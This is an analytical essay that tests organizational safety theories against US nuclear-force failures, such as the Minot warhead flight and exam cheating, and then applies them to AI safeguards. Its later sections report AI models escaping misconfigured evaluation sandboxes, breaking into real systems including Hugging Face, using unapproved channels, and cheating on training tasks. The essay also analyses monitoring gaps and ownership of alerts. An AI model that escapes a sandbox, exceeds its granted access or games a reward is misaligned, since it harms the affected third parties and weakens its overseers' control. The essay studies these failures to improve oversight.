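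Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996; 2015 edition). A group departs from its own standard, nothing bad follows, and the departure comes to seem normal. At NASA, the process had five steps: a sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that the actions she had first taken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules", and that the presidential commission on the accident had got this wrong.

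If the theory fits a case, we would expect people to have believed the practice was safe, discussed it openly and left records of those discussions. Secret rule-breaking would count against the theory.

The flight from Minot fits this theory only in part. Leaders at Barksdale talked freely to Raaberg about "spot checking" missiles, as if it were normal. But there is no sign that anyone had reviewed the risk of skipping the payload check and formally accepted it. Crews also had no warning sign like a damaged O-ring, because skipping the check had never visibly done harm.

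The Taiwan shipment fits the theory less well. Auditors reported several signs of danger, and managers responded by telling people to follow the rules. They never declared that leaving boxes unopened was acceptable.

The rings at Malmstrom and Charleston look more like ordinary cheating that peers tolerated than like what the theory describes. The Malmstrom officers who texted test answers knew it was forbidden and hid it from their superiors, and the Charleston instructors also hid what they were doing. The theory could explain the hints that Malmstrom crew commanders gave to newcomers, if the relevant group is the launch crews, whose own standard allowed help. But it doesn't explain photographing a classified answer, because a theory broad enough to cover that would cover any group of people who break a rule together.

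### Practical drift

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s accidentally shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. After almost two years, investigators had found no single culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributed the accident to "practical drift", the slow separation of daily practice from written procedure.

The drift is practical because it helps people do their jobs. Planners write rules for the worst day, when several units depend closely on one another. On ordinary days the units work mostly independently, so each adjusts the rules to suit its own work. When they do depend on one another, each acts as if the others were still following the original rules.

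The theory closely matches what happened at Minot. The handling team, the drivers, the controller and the aircrew had each shortened their own part of the work while relying on the others to do theirs. The theory also implies that crews not involved in the flight would have had similar habits, and the Defense Science Board found that they did.

The contractor's failure to open unmarked boxes at Hill looks like practical drift. The Air Force's decision to abolish its special category for nuclear parts does not fit the theory, because leaders made that decision formally and in writing. The theory also can't explain why people cheat, but it can explain why exam questions at Charleston went unchanged, which made cheating easier.

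Spencer and colleagues describe a kind of drift that is harder to detect. The checklist for loading missiles once required the crew to check each missile's safe setting, but someone removed this step in the decade before the Minot flight. It isn't clear whether anyone told headquarters. Raaberg found that the loading crew at Minot confirmed the setting anyway, so the missing step seems to have done no harm that day. But once someone edits a checklist to match a habit, an inspector who compares practice with procedure will find nothing wrong.

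The theory does not settle who should be punished. *Toward a Fail-Safe Air Force Culture* (Ericson 2012) quotes a 2001 speech in which General John Jumper, soon to be Air Force chief of staff, used the same shootdown as an example of lost discipline. Jumper said the F-15 pilots had failed in their primary mission and that "something should have been done". His view is compatible with Snook's, because a pilot can be responsible for identifying his target even if other people's habits made the mistake more likely.

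### Migration toward the boundary of safe work

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offered a reason why practice drifts. He pictured daily work as movement within three boundaries, beyond which the organization fails economically, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push for efficiency to avoid economic failure, and workers look for easier methods to avoid overload. Both pressures move the work toward the safety boundary.

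One of his examples was a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. People in different departments made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. Each was trying to be cost-effective, and none could easily see how the decisions combined.

Rasmussen thought layered safeguards were especially prone to decay because, when several checks protect against the same error, skipping one has no visible effect. He expected such checks to decay over time wherever pressure to cut costs dominates. Shortcuts that save time or money would support his theory, while departures from procedure that made work harder would count against it.

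Crews at Minot saved time by hitching up trailers before the payload check was finished, and the ferry flights were a cheaper way to move missiles. The Air Force had no competitors, but it gave up its central tracking of nuclear parts during a round of base closures. Instructors at Charleston worked 12-hour days, and stolen answers saved them hours of study.

Malmstrom fits Rasmussen's model less well because many of the officers could have passed honestly but cheated to get perfect scores. They were under pressure to do better than their colleagues, which is not one of the pressures in the model. It could be added, but adding a new pressure for every case that doesn't fit would make the model impossible to disprove.

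Rasmussen also argued that a safety campaign works only while it keeps pushing against the other pressures. This is consistent with the 2014 finding that attention to the earlier reforms had soon waned. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later study, reproduced the drift in a computer simulation. This shows that his mechanism is coherent, but not that it caused the failures in the nuclear forces.

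He doubted that wider safety margins would help much, because people tend to use them up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let workers practice near it. For a weapons handler, that might mean training in which some missiles listed as inert carry labels for live warheads.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) identify two prominent schools of thought in the sociology of safety. Charles Perrow founded the more pessimistic one, normal accident theory. He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however good their staff are. These systems are interactively complex, so small faults combine in ways operators can't foresee. They are also tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity.

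A 1980 accident near Damascus, Arkansas, fits this description well. The political scientist Scott Sagan recounts it in The American Scholar's *On the Brink*. A repairman dropped a socket, which fell about 70 feet and pierced a Titan II missile, spraying fuel into the silo. Two mechanics went in to find a way to stop the leak. One switched on a fan, and a spark ignited the vapor. The explosion threw a nine-megaton warhead 200 yards from the silo.

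The Minot flight and the Taiwan shipment developed much more slowly than the accidents Perrow describes. People had more than a day to find the warheads and three years to find the fuzes. The operators in Perrow's accidents struggle to understand what is happening, but anyone who had read a payload label or opened a box would have understood the problem at once. His theory therefore explains both cases poorly. It also explains little about the cheating, which was not an accident.

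High-reliability theory, developed by Todd La Porte, Karl Weick and others, began with organizations that do dangerous work but have very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These researchers credited backup checks, constant training, a readiness to report small errors and leaders who put safety first. The theory implies that failures should happen where these habits are weak. Donald's findings on the fuzes fit the theory well, because missile units recorded very few of their own faults. The discovery of the warheads at Barksdale also fits, because a backup check found them.

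Charleston is harder for the theory to explain. The Navy's reactor program had most of these habits, but dozens of people there kept quiet about the cheating. A supporter can fairly answer that the theory is about accidents and that the reactors ran safely. However, the theory also holds that such organizations stay safe partly because people report errors, and for years nobody at Charleston reported the cheating.

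Ericson, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, applied the theory to the nuclear forces. He argued for what he called a fail-safe culture and opposed the official goal of a "zero-defect" one. Leaders would decide which few outcomes must never happen, such as an accidental detonation, and make a specific person with enough authority responsible for preventing each one. They would treat smaller failures as the best source of information on preventing the large ones.

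Ericson also warned that a zero-defect culture pressures honorable people to sacrifice their integrity. His evidence was thin. It included an interview with an officer who had been a Strategic Air Command (SAC) guard in the late 1980s and was still too ashamed of what he had done to let Ericson give details. The warning was also general, but Ericson published it in October 2012, more than a year before the Air Force disclosed the cheating at Malmstrom. Most explanations of the scandal came after the disclosure.

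### Sagan on secrecy and redundancy

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified archives to test the two schools on SAC. He found a series of close calls that had been hidden from the public, and he thought they supported Perrow more than the optimists. In a closing passage reprinted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he wrote that the problems "reflect the inherent limits of organizational safety" and that the military had done better than anyone should reasonably have expected.

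Sagan also emphasized that organizations protect themselves. He writes in The American Scholar that after the Damascus explosion, the Air Force blamed the mechanic who had died and said nobody had ordered him to turn on the fan. The mechanic's surviving colleague strongly disputed this. Self-protection helps explain the cheating cases, because it implies that people will hide problems whenever exposure would hurt them. It also fits the sailor at Charleston who came forward, because he had started to worry more about being caught.

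Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that adding guards at nuclear sites after the terrorist attacks of 2001 could make the sites less secure. It identified three ways in which extra safeguards can backfire:

- **Common-mode error.** One fault defeats several safeguards at once.
- **Social shirking.** People do less because they expect others to do the work.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel protected take larger risks.

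Arms Control Wonk (2009) uses the 1968 crash of a B-52 near Thule, Greenland, to illustrate the danger of safeguards that are not independent. The bomber's crew had been watching the early-warning radar at Thule to help distinguish an attack on the base from a broken communications link. If the bomber had crashed into the base, the radar and the bomber backing it up could have gone silent together, as they would have in an attack.

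Sagan thought shirking explained the Minot flight. He wrote that nobody checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would. One tow driver fits this account, since he took a colleague's word that his pylon was ready. But the other driver skipped his check because he was sure his missiles were inert, and supervisors relied on several records that repeated one mistake. These last two failures are closer to common-mode errors, in which a single fault defeats several checks. Holding each person to account for their own check should reduce shirking, but it may not help when everyone shares a false belief.

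The fuzes also show a common-mode error, because the stock record and the label on the box were wrong in the same way. At Charleston, the Navy relied on the oral and practical exams to back up the written one, though it isn't clear whether anyone guarded the written exam less carefully as a result.

Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's arguments prove only that planners need to think carefully about how many guards to use, as Sagan acknowledged. They do not show that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit. The same caution applies to Minot, where removing the check at Barksdale as redundant would have been a mistake, because it caught the warheads after every earlier check had failed.

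The table rates how well each theory fits each case. The ratings are judgments, and "none" means the theory does not address that kind of failure.

| Theory | Minot flight | Taiwan shipment | Malmstrom cheating | Charleston cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | Partial | Weak | Partial for hints, weak for texted answers | Weak |
| Practical drift | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial (unchanged exam questions) |
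| Migration toward the boundary | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Normal accidents | Weak | Weak | None | None |
| High reliability | Partial | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Self-protection | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Redundancy problem | Strong | Partial | Weak | Unclear |

### Why "complacency" explains little

Complacency is a feeling of safety that makes people less watchful than the danger requires. Officials often use the word after a failure. In its 2008 plan for rebuilding its nuclear forces, the Air Force promised "no tolerance for complacency or shortcuts".

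Calling a crew complacent often only restates the outcome. An investigator learns that a crew skipped a check, concludes that the crew was complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason it skipped the check. Complacency explains a failure only if an observer could have measured it beforehand and it is more common among crews that fail than among crews that don't. The transport crew at Barksdale had as much reason to feel safe as the people at Minot, yet it did the check.

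A more useful version of the idea is that people overestimate how much a run of successes proves. The flight from Minot was the sixth of its kind. Suppose that the first five had all carried the correct missiles and that each flight had the same chance *p* of carrying a wrong one. Five correct flights in a row would still happen one time in 20 if

(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.45.

Five good flights therefore rule out only a very high error rate. Crews also had years of other work to go on, so their confidence was more reasonable than this calculation suggests. But an observer could test this version of the theory by asking crews in advance how likely they thought a mistake was.

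### Individual leaders or long neglect

Writers on the nuclear forces disagree about how far back to look for causes. Ruch, an Air National Guard lieutenant, blamed the Minot flight on a series of failures by low-level leaders that he thought senior executives had not addressed. His account fits the uncorrected slides and the unreturned phone call. It is less convincing about the shortcuts at other bases, because if many junior leaders let similar habits form, their training or supervision probably had something in common.

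Spencer and colleagues took the opposite view, listing five root causes: changes in national policy, reorganization, a loss of institutional focus, failures of leadership and scattered expertise. They also cited an internal Air Force report from 1998 that described many of the problems investigators found a decade later, but noted that airmen in the nuclear field still kept to high standards. This is consistent with the other warnings of that decade. But all five causes also affected the missile wings, which kept signing for their warheads.

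Fujii-Takamoto criticized the Air Force's investigation of Malmstrom for relying on psychologist James Reason's model of human error. He thought it lacked the historical context needed to explain the cheating. He preferred a framework by Lee Bolman and Terrence Deal, which covers an organization's structure, management of people, internal politics and culture. He concluded that nearly 25 years of "benign neglect" had led to the scandal.

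The framework is a useful reminder to look beyond the people who cheated. But every organization has structure, people, politics and culture, so the framework does not predict which ones will fail. Some evidence also counts against the conclusion about neglect. Senior leaders had not neglected the Navy's reactor program in this way, and former launch officers described cheating that took place in the 1970s.

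### Hindsight and the missing baseline

Investigators looked for decay in these organizations because something had gone wrong. Rasmussen thought people almost never follow rules to the letter, so after an accident it is easy to find someone who broke a rule by following established practice. To show that shortcuts caused a failure, an investigator also needs to know how common they were in units that did not fail.

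Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 similar units take shortcuts and that these have no effect on which units fail. Investigators who examine four failed units will find shortcuts in all four with probability

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

If only 20 of the 100 units take shortcuts, the probability is

0.2⁴ = 0.0016.

Finding shortcuts after four failures is strong evidence that shortcuts contribute to failure if they are rare elsewhere, but very weak evidence if they are common. The Defense Science Board found similar habits in other bomber crews, which supports the theory of practical drift but also shows that crews could have such habits without losing track of any warheads.

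Claims of decline also need a comparison with earlier years, and the SAC years were not safe. Ericson cites an official list of 32 accidents involving US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. The Air Force was involved in 28 of them, or about 0.9 a year over those 31 years. In May 1957, a B-36 crew accidentally dropped a nuclear weapon while approaching Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. The weapon's conventional explosives detonated on impact, and only one safety procedure prevented a nuclear detonation.

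Nothing that happened between 2006 and 2014 was as dangerous as that. But SAC had far more weapons, flew with them routinely, and its weapons had less safe designs, so the lower number of accidents does not show that later crews were more careful. Some of the Air Force accidents may have happened outside SAC. A fair comparison would divide handling errors by the number of times people handled weapons. The Air Force can do something like this for flying, where its rate of serious accidents fell from 44.22 per 100,000 hours in 1947 to 0.80 in 2009. Ericson found no comparable data for nuclear work and acknowledged that he could not tell what part SAC's culture had played in its accidents.

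The record of less serious events is even patchier. The journalist Eric Schlosser reportedly obtained 245 pages on incidents in the ten years to 1967. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *USAF Nuclear Accidents prior to 1967* looked in Sagan's book for an incident Schlosser had publicized and could not find it. Sagan spent years on the subject and may still have missed serious events, so probably nobody has a reliable count of skipped checks from the same period.

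Recent figures have the opposite problem, because inspectors looked much harder after 2007. An unnamed security official quoted by In From the Cold (2009), a blog, compared the run of failed nuclear inspections to a police crackdown in high-crime areas, when arrests go up even if crime does not. One anonymous official is weak evidence, but the effect he described is likely whenever inspections become stricter.

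The most serious risk is also the hardest to measure. NTI's *A Perfect Record* points out that assessing the risk of an event that has never happened involves limited data and subjective judgments, and that assessors may give too little weight to human error.

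## What the nuclear record implies for AI safeguards

Like people who assess nuclear risk, AI developers often have to prepare for events that have never happened. Their safeguards include testing before release, access limits and monitoring. The argument for learning from the nuclear failures goes like this:

1. Much of the work of running AI safeguards is routine.
2. When a safeguard works, nothing visible happens.
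3. Prestige goes to the people who build more capable models.
4. Practice will therefore drift away from the intended standard unless someone with enough authority owns it.

### Who has made the comparison

Researchers have made parts of this argument before. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, reviewed the research on high-reliability organizations and concluded that in high-risk uses, people and the AI system must together function as a high-reliability organization. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses these organizations' preoccupation with failure as a model for how safety researchers should work. But most of the lessons researchers draw from the nuclear field come from power plants. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes researchers who study the nuclear industry's regulators,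 liability law and incident reporting to work out how a government might oversee AI.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues apply Vaughan's theory to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026). They find four mechanisms in the Challenger launch, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structures that keep safety information from people who could act on it, and outside oversight that loses its independence. They think all four operate in AI development, and that a company can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure.

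Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw similar lessons from Chernobyl and other disasters. They disagree with much of the AI safety field about what the danger is. They look for risk in how particular systems interact with the people and organizations around them, and they reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself.

These authors rely mainly on sudden accidents, so the comparison with Minot, Taiwan and the two exam scandals needs its own evidence.

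### How well the premises hold

There is good evidence that safeguard work is routine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes much of this work at the company, which makes the Claude models. Someone has to confirm that a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for testing a model, is closed, and decide whether an automated warning about a training task is real. Testers run cybersecurity evaluations many thousands of times. This is closer to a breakout crew's work than to a scientist's, although building a new monitor is research and probably isn't boring in the same way.

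Success is also hard to see. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who warns that organizations mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. A lapse at Anthropic shows how long such a mistake can last. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had not spotted the gap earlier.

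A clean record over those months would have proved little. Suppose, with an invented rate, that one unfiltered chat in 100 million would give someone serious help with a weapon. The chance of no such chat among 133 million is

e^(−1.33) ≈ 0.26.

So about one time in four, a company could switch off a filter that mattered and see nothing go wrong for eleven months.

The evidence on prestige is weaker. Kroll and colleagues contrast organizations that value maintenance with those that mainly reward technical novelty, and think AI developers tend to prize speed and novelty. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who left AI companies and said products had taken priority. People who resign in protest are a biased sample, much like the former launch officers who talked to reporters about cheating. Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that major developers employ substantial safety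 teams and that some make talking about safety part of their commercial identity.

Figures on pay and promotion, like the promotion rates that Schlesinger's task force collected for bomber navigators, would be better evidence. They would have to separate safety research from the daily running of safeguards, because researchers can publish new monitoring methods but nobody publishes routine checks that a monitor is switched on.

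Leaders can change what counts as important work, at least for a while. In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers into safeguards, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. These assignments were temporary, however. The missile force had trouble keeping good people in the missile field, and a company that lends engineers to security will also need people who want to stay in security work.

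### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, dating back to April, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations in an outside tester's environment. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities. They had been told they had no internet access, but someone had left a connection open by mistake.

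Anthropic wrote that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It lacked a process to verify that sandboxes were sealed. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. The security effort that began in April had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

Reviewing a sample is a sensible way to estimate how often something common happens, but a poor way to find something rare. Suppose that an automated reviewer reads a random 5 percent of transcripts and never misses an escape, and that escapes appear in three transcripts. These numbers are invented. The chance of finding at least one is

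1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 percent.

This looks like poor setup combined with unclear ownership. Drift requires an earlier, better practice that people abandoned, and Anthropic does not describe one. The closest nuclear case is the shipment to Taiwan. There too, a statement about the contents was wrong, the work involved more than one organization, and the people relying on the statement had no second source that would contradict it.

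Anthropic began its investigation because OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had disclosed an incident of its own, just as a sailor at Charleston came forward after reading about Malmstrom. News of one failure seems to be an effective prompt to look for others, but it is unreliable because it depends on a competitor's bad luck and candor.

The gap in the biological weapons filters was also a fault of setup. It began in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with those safeguards, so it did not result from a lapse in earlier coverage of the contractors.

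Anthropic's review of training tasks is a better candidate for drift. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. A model can learn to cheat if a flaw in a task lets it earn the reward that way. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms. In April it froze changes to its production tasks for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems.

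Rasmussen's theory would predict that overworked reviewers approve things without checking them carefully. But the company has not said whether reviewers dismissed a larger share of valid warnings as their workload grew. They may have made mistakes at the same rate from the start.

### OpenAI's early warnings

In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of their test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had several chances to notice that something was wrong before the break-in, according to its own account in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report it published on the same day:

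- **Late May:** An internal team sees one of the models exchanging messages through an unapproved channel and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an evaluation, and on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required.
- **4–5 July:** A service that the models have misused fails late on 4 July, and the security team opens an incident the next day.
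- **7 July:** Evaluations resume after repairs.
- **11–13 July:** The models compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its own investigation to the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier.

The leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the unapproved channel or understand what the messages meant. According to the summary of the report in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to warnings contributed to the incident.

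At Minot, a bay chief who knew the pylon was wrong called a supervisor, who let the move go ahead without calling her back. At OpenAI, the knowledge was also inside the organization several weeks before it was needed. In both cases, no one was clearly responsible for acting on the warning. Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident in their discussion of false assurance from past success, but the chronology is better evidence for another mechanism they describe, in which information fails to reach people with authority.

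The advice of 27 June looks most like the normalization of deviance, because staff saw a warning sign and let the work continue. But one decision does not show that such decisions had become normal. A fair judgment would also require knowing how many similar alerts had been harmless, since every responder lets some alerts pass and only the bad decisions end up in a report.

Like Anthropic with its filters, OpenAI had a safeguard but had not run it everywhere it should have. It already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations in question.

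### The pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to a Semafor report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

The company changed its policy openly, and as far as the public record shows, nobody there had quietly stopped following the pledge while it remained on paper. The nearest nuclear precedent is the Air Force memorandum of July 1999 that moved nuclear parts into general supply. A formal decision can do more damage than a crew's bad habit because it applies everywhere at once and inspectors will treat the result as compliant, but outsiders can also read the decision and object to it.

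Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether a company that revises its policies is learning or normalizing deviance by lowering its standards. Revisions should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, and competitors' actions if it is normalizing deviance. A policy condition that depends on a competitor's position points toward normalizing deviance. However, a company might honestly conclude that pausing alone would leave the field to less careful rivals, and a revision made for that reason would still look like normalizing deviance under this test. One revision is also too few to show a pattern.

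Anthropic still paused some work later that year, including the April freeze and a halt of several weeks to its riskier training tasks after the July disclosures. Nothing required these pauses, so the practice may not outlast the leaders who chose it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* now sets public goals, many of which require departments to work together. The Air Force's 2008 roadmap also set public goals, but keeping someone responsible for them five years later was harder than setting them.

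| Event | Best classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | Poor setup and unclear ownership | One layer of defense, and no process for verifying that sandboxes were sealed |
| Missing filters on contractors' chats | Poor setup | The gap began when Anthropic introduced the safeguard |
| Valid warnings about training tasks dismissed | Possible drift | The workload had outgrown the review, but there is no earlier error rate to compare |
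| Warnings at OpenAI before the break-in | Missing ownership | One team's knowledge did not reach the leaders of the response |
| OpenAI's monitors absent from evaluations | Poor setup | They covered other work but not this |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge | Open policy change | The company published the new policy |

Only one of the six is plausibly a case of drift, so the argument's conclusion needs to change. The nuclear cases are more useful here for identifying where no one is responsible and where there are single points of failure than for predicting that good habits will decay.

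### Independent second checks

The OpenAI technical report recommends several overlapping, independent safeguards. The flight from Minot shows why independence matters, since four groups can provide little more protection than one if the last three trust the first.

It also matters whether the second check can stop the work or only cancel the first check's warning. Suppose that an automated monitor flags 90 percent of flawed training tasks, and that a human reviewer recognizes 70 percent of real flaws. If the reviewer sees only flagged tasks and can dismiss the flag, the pair removes

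0.9 × 0.7 = 63 percent

of the flawed tasks, which is worse than the monitor alone. If the reviewer examines every task separately and either can block it, the pair removes

1 − (0.1 × 0.3) = 97 percent.

These figures are invented, but the first arrangement is roughly what Anthropic described. The company is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag, which should help. The second requires a human to look at everything, and the company already could not keep up.

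Extra checks in the nuclear forces took time and sometimes added danger. Recording old scratches took technicians an extra hour, and a ban on a hoist with short bolts led crews to move bombs in a more dangerous way. A developer should therefore add second checks where a wrong assumption would do the most harm, such as before a test in a sandbox that may be open to the internet. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and to have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision before the real test begins.

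Developers could also slip tasks with known flaws into the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. This would test the review process on an ordinary day, as the surprise evaluation at Minot did in June 2007.

### Named owners

OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

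This may be the most useful change either company has announced, because it settles in advance what happens when people are unsure. Kroll and colleagues argue that letting people raise concerns achieves little unless the organization has agreed beforehand to treat those concerns as decisive. On 27 June, staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that a severe alert was false before continuing.

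The rule could fail if it summons people too often. If monitors wrongly raise a severe alert in 1 run in 1,000, an evaluation with 10,000 runs would produce about ten false alarms, and someone who has answered nine of them has a good reason to dismiss the tenth quickly. The developer would need to track how often staff override alerts and whether they were right to do so.

The owner of a safeguard also needs enough rank to get problems fixed. According to the OpenAI report, a group of safety leaders from across the company assesses safeguards and makes recommendations to management, and a board committee oversees both. Making recommendations gives the group less power than making decisions would. In the Air Force, a colonel could identify a problem and still not get the money to fix it. But appointing a powerful owner had drawbacks and limits too. Creating Global Strike Command took up the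 time of people who were also needed for repairs, and instructors in the Navy's reactor program cheated even though an admiral was in charge.

### Reporting errors without a career penalty

Barkett and colleagues want an incident reporting system for AI modeled on the one for US aviation, which is anonymous and does not assign fault. Kroll and colleagues likewise favor investigations that aim to improve the system rather than find someone to blame.

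The nuclear cases partly support this. Fear kept some people at Charleston quiet about the cheating, but people in other units stopped reporting old problems because nobody ever did anything about them, and amnesty doesn't help with that. The team at OpenAI that saw the warning signs in May seems to have had a problem of the second kind, since the public accounts mention no fear of punishment and the information did not reach the people who needed it.

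Some bad news reaches senior managers but goes no further. Kroll and colleagues describe how a stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed the danger from rising interest rates. The bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later it collapsed. An AI company could likewise change the assumptions behind an evaluation if it dislikes the result. A written reply to each safety objection, which Barkett and colleagues recommend, would at least leave evidence of who changed what.

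The drawback of a no-fault system is that some people will use it to excuse things they did deliberately. Supervisors have to judge whether an error was honest, which calls for training, or deliberate, which calls for discipline, and two supervisors may disagree.

A similar problem exists between companies. A developer that discloses an incident embarrasses itself and helps its rivals find their own faults, as OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic. If disclosure brings mostly punishment, companies will have less reason to look for incidents.

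### Tests kept apart from rewards

A test that decides a career measures both knowledge and willingness to cheat. The AI equivalent is an evaluation that decides whether a model can go on sale, and the people who run it may work for the company that wants to sell the model.

Making such a test pass-fail, as the Air Force did, would not help much, because the reward in a release decision comes from passing, which makes it closer to the exam at Charleston than the ones at Malmstrom. A better arrangement would have developers run tests used only to find and repair faults, while a different team with no stake in the launch date decides on release using tests the developers have not seen.

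Old tests lose their value as people learn the answers. The Navy hardly changed its questions for ten years. AI developers revise theirs much faster, but often in response to the last failure. After the July disclosures, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe, and that it had added evaluations aimed at the behavior it had seen. Adding them was reasonable, but it resembles the nuclear headquarters' practice of adding a process after every incident, and the new evaluations provide little information about the next kind of failure.

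Launch officers cheated for perfect scores, and some AI models cheat during training. In both cases, rewarding cheating produced more of it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks with known loopholes. In later simulations, the model took harmful actions to complete its assignments, to a degree that the company's public models did not. The remedies differ because a launch officer knows the rule and fears for his career, whereas training adjusts a model's behavior directly. But the practical lesson for managers, as at Malmstrom, is to find out which behavior they are actually rewarding.

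### Outside audit and the inspection problem

Barkett and colleagues want outside evaluators who do not depend on the developer for access or money and can publish what they find. Few people are qualified for this, and the expertise builds up inside the developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports an immediate shortage of suitable auditing organizations but predicts that demand will produce more. The Air Force had a similar problem before the Minot flight, when its inspectors' nuclear experience was shrinking.

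*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors judge whether a company's culture seeks out hidden faults, as well as whether it has a policy. This is good advice, but auditors can easily end up grading what a company writes about its culture instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) did this when it gave one developer 75 percent for a strong risk culture. The evidence it quoted was a passage in the developer's own framework about embedding "risk-aware practices into the daily work" of its staff. By the same method, the Air Force would have scored well in 2008 for promising no tolerance for complacency.

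Two arrangements announced in September 2026 raise the question of inspection. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so and OpenAI pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. At the end of the month, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

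Embedded evaluators have a clear advantage over visiting inspectors because they see routine work, not just the team a company picks for an inspection. But they can become too friendly with the people they watch. At Boeing, employees acting on behalf of the aviation regulator did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX, and Barkett and colleagues argue that years of trust had replaced independent verification. Being on site also doesn't guarantee that evaluators will catch misconduct. The director of the Navy's reactor program had his own representatives at Charleston throughout the years of cheating there.

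The effect of audits under the White House accord depends on what happens when an auditor finds a fault. When an outside Pentagon team failed nuclear units that the Air Force had passed, only the Air Force's grade counted. An AI auditor would be in the same position as the Pentagon team if its bad reports changed nothing. This also applies to legally required audits, such as Illinois's, although a legislature can at least attach a penalty.

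Too much auditing of the wrong things is also a danger. Some nuclear units came to see passing inspections as their mission. If several states, the federal government and a company's own board each demand separate evidence, engineers will spend time collecting documents when they should be fixing sandboxes. One unannounced audit that tests whether a few critical safeguards work would be more useful than several that count policies.

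### Where the comparison fails

Drift is a departure from a written standard, and much AI practice has no such standard. Anthropic began requiring its training tasks to follow an agreed specification only during the overhaul it started in April 2026. Barkett and colleagues write that without a mature standard, whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. The lack of standards probably explains why the 2026 cases look more like poor setup than decay. Strict checklists also have limited value, because developers change their systems so often that a procedure written in spring may no longer fit by autumn.

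AI companies also have competitors. No rival profited when the Air Force neglected its bombers' nuclear mission, but an AI company that pauses may lose customers and staff. OpenAI says that its improvements came at significant cost and delayed its research. Competition makes ownership of safety inside a single company less effective than it was in the Navy, which is one reason Anthropic supports pacing that all developers could verify. Competition can also help if customers care about safety, but that is hard to rely on.

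Another difference is how quickly mistakes come to light. A warhead does not look for an unlocked door. A capable model working on a difficult task may try every door it can find, so a gap that could have stayed harmless for years at Minot may last only days in an evaluation. If 1 run in 1,000 finds an open gap, an evaluation of 5,000 runs will find it with probability

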